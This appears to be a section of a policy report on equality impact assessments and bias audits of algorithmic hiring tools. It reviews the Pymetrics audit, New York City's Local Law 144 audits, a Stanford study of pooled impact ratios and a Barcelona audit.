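Cost is the most obvious difficulty. The parcel company had to run a trial, review exit interviews and persuade a vendor to retrain its model, none of which a firm hiring three people a year could afford. IFOW later addressed this by having firms decide early on whether a full assessment is proportionate. Combining the EIA with the data protection assessment would also avoid some duplication.

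It is harder to help employers get the information they need. They usually buy these systems, and IFOW accepted that how well they can assess a system depends on what its vendor discloses. It hoped that responsible buyers would change the market by asking better questions. A supermarket chain might manage this, but a small care home has little bargaining power. The proposed Act dealt with the problem better by placing duties on developers. A vendor with 500 customers could then examine its shared training data once, instead of leaving each customer to try. Each employer would still have to check the results for its own applicants.

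The assessment could also become a box-ticking exercise. When ICO staff assessed their own recruitment policy, they wrote in one entry that the changes had "potential to have a positive impact" where teams actively encouraged diversity. The measures listed beside it were interview coaching and information sessions for managers. These may be sensible, but the entry includes no figure that could later show whether they had worked. IFOW's prototype should be harder to complete in this way because it requires employers to evaluate actual impacts and act on them, but there is no published pilot to show whether they would.

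Even a careful assessment may do little for someone the system has already rejected unfairly. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2023) divides algorithmic impact assessments into ten components, including harms and redress, and examines how each can fail. The four choices in IFOW's prototype are mainly about preventing harm. The 2023 assessment also requires lasting ways for people to challenge decisions and seek redress.

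The most serious weakness is that employers assess themselves. An employer who wants to keep a system has an interest in finding it fair, and even a well-meaning one can start from a false assumption. The ICO's findings suggest that some employers wrongly believe that a person makes each decision, and they will therefore leave out the safeguards for automated decisions. Thomas proposed a statutory duty, but a duty alone would still leave employers to assess themselves. The proposed Act would help most by letting regulators demand the full assessment and by giving unions and other groups the right to know what an employer had found.

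Those groups could do little unless employers published some information. Employers have no general duty to publish an EIA, and under the recruiters' guidance, publishing even the data protection assessment is only good practice. New York City requires employers to publish a summary of their bias audits, but the summary covers much less than an EIA. IFOW's proposed Act would have made summaries public and given regulators access to the rest. This seems a reasonable compromise, because an employer that has to publish everything may avoid writing down anything a claimant could use. The record could also help the employer in a tribunal, where it would have to show that it had considered less discriminatory ways of hiring.

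## Has later evidence supported the report's criticisms?

Since 2020, researchers have examined one vendor's testing process from the inside, collected the audits that New York employers must publish, and analysed millions of real screening decisions. None of these studies was designed to test IFOW's report, but together they cover most of its criticisms.

### American standards

IFOW's 2022 review of 36 hiring tools found that only a few providers said anything about how they tried to make their systems fair. Those few referred almost exclusively to guidance from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the source of the four-fifths rule. This fits the 2020 finding but is modest evidence, because IFOW gave no count of these providers and could report only what they chose to disclose. The review also covered hiring tools, not auditing tools, and describes the market in 2022.

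*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides firmer evidence, using four years of data from Pymetrics, the games-based vendor. London was the most common city in the data, yet Pymetrics asked applicants everywhere to describe themselves using the US government's racial categories. A British employer could not have used the answers to compare its Indian and Pakistani applicants, for example.

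### The audit that Pymetrics passed

In summer 2020, a few months after IFOW's report, computer scientists at Northeastern University audited Pymetrics' screening product. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) explain how the company tested its models before launch. Pymetrics trained each model on the game results of an employer's best performers, typically 50 to 100 people, then tested it on a separate reference group, usually of more than 10,000 past players who had stated their sex and race. If the impact ratio for any sex or racial group fell below 0.8, the company retrained or abandoned the model.

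The auditors had access to the source code and asked five questions:

- Did the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly?
- Did the models use sex or race directly?
- Could faulty or rigged training data produce a biased model that escaped the test?
- Could a careless or malicious employee release an unfair model?
- Did the way Pymetrics prepared its data, particularly how it filled in missing game results, distort the test?

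Wilson and colleagues concluded that Pymetrics had passed the audit. They found that the calculation was correct and that the models did not use sex or race as inputs. They tried to get a biased model past the checks by manipulating the training data, and failed each time. Nothing in the software stopped an employee from uploading an untested model, but a checklist of over 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist made this unlikely. Some groups had more missing results than others, but filling the gaps in other ways barely changed the impact ratios.

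The auditors acknowledged that they had left much out. They had agreed in advance not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or the groups it covered, and not to test combinations of groups, such as Black women. They did not examine whether the games predicted job performance, or Pymetrics's yearly checks on models already in use. They could not directly confirm that the reference group resembled real applicants. Pymetrics paid the university for the work, and four of the paper's eight authors were Pymetrics employees. To protect their independence, the auditors took full payment before delivering their findings, published the contract and kept final control of the text.

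The Pymetrics audit carefully answered a narrow but useful question. It showed that the company did what it said it did before launching a model. An employer who heard only that the product had "passed an audit" could easily have assumed that it showed much more. The word "audit" also covers very different kinds of review. Hilliard pointed out in her guest post for IFOW that HireVue's published audit relied on discussions with stakeholders, whereas the Pymetrics audit examined code.

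### What New York City requires

New York City went further and made audits compulsory under Local Law 144, which it has enforced since 5 July 2023. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use a covered tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

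Under Local Law 144, an independent auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of selection rates. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require an employer to act on a bad result. An employer whose tool passed women at half the rate of men could comply by publishing the result, although it might still break discrimination law.

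*Null Compliance* (2024) avoids the term "bias audit" for these exercises because they measure only one kind of bias, and only by race and gender, not age or disability.

Employers also have wide discretion over whether the law covers their software. In its *Independent bias audit* (2026), PwC reserves the right to argue that its tool falls outside the law. The audit's figures come from PwC's historic data because the firm had not yet deployed the tool. Testing before launch is sensible, but it cannot show how the tool treats later applicants.

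Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law has been weak. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the State Comptroller reviewed the first two years of enforcement and called the system "ineffective". When auditors rang the city's hotline with test enquiries about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department.

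### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent over a year searching for every audit published under the law. By November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The low number does not prove that the other companies broke the law, because some may have decided that it did not apply to them.

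Missing demographic data was the most common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not stated their sex or race, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The auditors left them out of the calculation, which can change the result considerably. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women pass, the published impact ratio is 45% ÷ 50% = 0.9. If another 50 applicants had not stated their sex, and all of them were women who did not pass, the women's selection rate would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6.

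Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many people were missing. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They accepted that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group, and when they assumed the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%. In the example, 25 of the 50 would then be women. If none of them passed, the women's rate would be 45 out of 125, or 36%, and the ratio would be 0.72. The 70% and 28% figures are possibilities, not estimates of how many tools actually fail.

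Another problem was that the law lets an auditor combine results from several employers and many kinds of job, so an employer can publish an audit that contains little or none of its own data. Readers usually could not tell how much of the data came from that employer. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of HireVue tools that appeared to include results from the same underlying analyses. For 62% of the audits, the researchers could not identify the job.

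Auditors may use test data when they lack enough real data, and 16% of the reports relied on it. One of these audits used randomly generated scores for applicants, and another used data in which every group had the same selection rate, so neither result reveals much about how the tool treats real people.

The scoring measure can also miss unequal outcomes, because few employers accept everyone who scores above the median. If 100 men and 100 women take a test and 50 of each score above the median, the audit reports an impact ratio of 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, who include 15 men and 5 women, the impact ratio at that cut-off is 5% ÷ 15% = 0.33.

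Auditors applied even the basic formula inconsistently. No impact ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained at least one that did, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

IFOW's complaint about snapshots also holds up fairly well, even though the law requires a new audit every year. The researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, and some of those successors appeared to use data from the same period as before. An employer that reuses old data can renew its audit without learning anything about its recent applicants.

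### Passing overall and failing for particular jobs

Pooling applications across positions can hide disparities, as the Pymetrics records show. Bommasani and colleagues, a Stanford-led team, analysed about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, made between December 2018 and December 2022. Overall, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is therefore 52.5 ÷ 58.3 = 0.90, which is above 0.8. Pymetrics' own researchers had published a similar pooled analysis and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny under US rules.

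But people apply for particular jobs, and American guidelines look for discrimination job by job. A small example shows how the two views can differ:

| Job | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Warehouse worker | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Salesperson | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.00 |
| All three jobs | 180 of 300 | 160 of 300 | 0.89 |

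The tool passes the four-fifths rule overall because its even results for two jobs are combined with its results for the third, analyst, where Black applicants are still at a disadvantage.

Bommasani and colleagues counted a position as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was too large to put down to chance. They also corrected for the number of positions tested, since some would fail by luck alone. The results were:

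| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the highest rate there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

About a tenth of positions were affected, but they accounted for a quarter of Black applicants' applications because they attracted more applications than average. Results by sex were much better, with fewer than 1% of women's applications going to positions with adverse impact on women as a whole. When Black women were counted as a separate group, 44% of their applications went to positions with adverse impact on that group. Combinations of characteristics can therefore matter a great deal, though in this case an audit of each position by race would already have revealed a problem.

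These disparities appeared even though Pymetrics tested its models before launch. The two studies are compatible because Wilson and colleagues checked a sample of models against a reference group, while Bommasani and colleagues looked at actual applicants. The applicants for a given job may have differed from the reference group, but neither study establishes that this caused the disparities. Neither study examined whether Pymetrics caught and replaced the failing models through its yearly checks.

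Pymetrics now has a yearly audit under the New York law, and its *Understanding Your Assessment* presents the audit as ensuring legal compliance. The city's worked example for such audits appears to merge all of a vendor's data, and merging data this way hid the disparities in the Stanford study.

The study has important limits. It covers one vendor's games, and software that reads CVs may behave differently. About 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four racial groups. The researchers think they undercounted the problem, partly because they had to exclude positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. They also could not tell whether the models picked good employees, or whether a less discriminatory method would have worked as well. Their figures therefore justify an investigation but do not prove that any employer broke the law.

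### Repeated rejection

The same data allow a partial test of IFOW's warning that machine learning could shut people out of work at scale, whether or not they share a protected characteristic. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% were recommended for none. The software rejected 42% of applications on average, so if the four decisions were unrelated, about 3% of people would be rejected all four times. Bommasani and colleagues compared more carefully, using each position's own rejection rate, and again found more repeated rejection than chance would produce.

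They also examined an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American employers. Repeated rejections in that experiment were about as common as would be expected by chance. This suggests that dependence on one vendor increased repeated rejections, although the two sets of jobs differed. Pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against an applicant at more than one employer.

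Complete exclusion looks less likely. The researchers asked Pymetrics to run 939 applicants through 495 models, and every applicant received at least 52 recommendations. However, few people apply for hundreds of jobs, so someone could still be rejected for every job they apply for. Some applicants whom the software repeatedly rejected may also have been unsuited to the work, but the study had no independent measure of their ability.

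### A wider audit in Barcelona

Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, matches job seekers with employers. A staff member turns each vacancy into search terms, runs them on a commercial platform called TalentClue and chooses a shortlist from the results. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined seven stages of this process, from the arrival of a vacancy to the employer's decision, using data on about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies between 2017 and 2022.

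Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which is not a statistically significant difference. The shortlists were less balanced:

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay below €15,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% | 1.01 |
| Pay of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
| Pay above €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
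| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |

Women did as well as men in the search for low-paid and part-time work, but worse where the pay or hours were better. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, the ratio was 0.77.

The wider audit also found things that no impact ratio could have revealed. The platform let staff filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded when they did so or what search terms they used. TalentClue did not disclose how it matched or ranked people. The data contained no candidates aged 55 or over, although people of that age made up 15.6% of the city's workforce. This may reflect how the data were prepared, but if they really were absent, comparing pass rates could not have shown it, because there would have been no pass rate to calculate for them.

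The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates also changed over time, falling from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while shortlisting became less common for everyone. An audit of either year would have given a misleading impression of the other.

Galdón-Clavell argues that a conventional audit would have cleared this system. An audit that compared only registrations with hires would have done so, but a simple check of shortlisting in 2017 would have shown a large gap, so the choice of stage to measure also matters. Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, an auditing firm, and so has an interest in arguing for broader audits. The data lacked candidates' qualifications and experience, and 24% of records did not include gender, so the audit could not establish how far the candidates, the platform or the staff caused the gaps.

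### Is measurement at fault, or the rules?

All of this evidence can support a more favourable view of technical audits than IFOW's. Bommasani and colleagues found the disparities at Pymetrics by applying the four-fifths rule and a standard significance test to individual positions instead of the whole customer base. The Barcelona audit also used ordinary impact ratios, with the data divided by pay, hours and age. In New York, 53% of the published audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8, so even weak audits produced warnings that somebody could have followed up.

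On this view, poor data and permissive rules cause much of the trouble. A city could require results for each job at the employer's actual cut-off, limit the use of test data and make auditors report how missing data might change the results. Gerchick and colleagues recommend several such changes, along with a public register of audits and proper enforcement. None of these changes would require an equality impact assessment.

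This is a good answer to the complaints about pooling and snapshots, but a weaker one to IFOW's complaint that employers cannot learn from an audit what to do next. Even with nearly half a million records, the Barcelona audit could not separate the effects of the platform from those of the staff using it. The Stanford study covered four million applications but could not establish whether the needs of the job justified the models, which is often what a British tribunal would have to decide. Better statistics would leave less to investigate, but somebody would still need to examine the job, the search terms and the definition of a good employee. An EIA could help if it made employers record these choices from the start.

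### What nobody has tested

IFOW's most important claim, that an EIA would do more for equality than an audit alone, remains untested. No published study appears to compare employers who carried out an EIA with similar employers who only audited their systems. A large organisation could run such a study. For example, a retailer with 40 sites could introduce the assessment at 20 of them, chosen at random, and a year later compare hiring for the same jobs between the two groups.

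The comparison group would be essential. In Barcelona, the gap between men and women narrowed by about five percentage points with no documented attempt to reduce it. If the agency had introduced an EIA in 2018, people could easily have credited the EIA with that change.

There is also little evidence about what employers do after a bad audit. Gerchick and colleagues could compare the 2023 and 2024 results for some tools, but it was often unclear from the reports whether the tool had changed in between. Pymetrics tried to correct its models before launch, and disparities still appeared in use. That is only one company's method, however, and is weak evidence about the auditing tools IFOW reviewed. Nobody seems to have repeated IFOW's review. Its suggestions that employers should consult staff and aim beyond the legal minimum are also untested in hiring.

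Most of the evidence is American, and none of these studies measured a British employer's hiring against the Equality Act. The Pymetrics data include some British applicants, but the researchers did not report separate results for them. The law in Barcelona is closer to Britain's, because Spanish and EU law also prohibit indirect discrimination without setting a numerical threshold. However, the public agency studied there compiles shortlists for other employers, which makes it unlike most British recruiters. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, which should provide more evidence.
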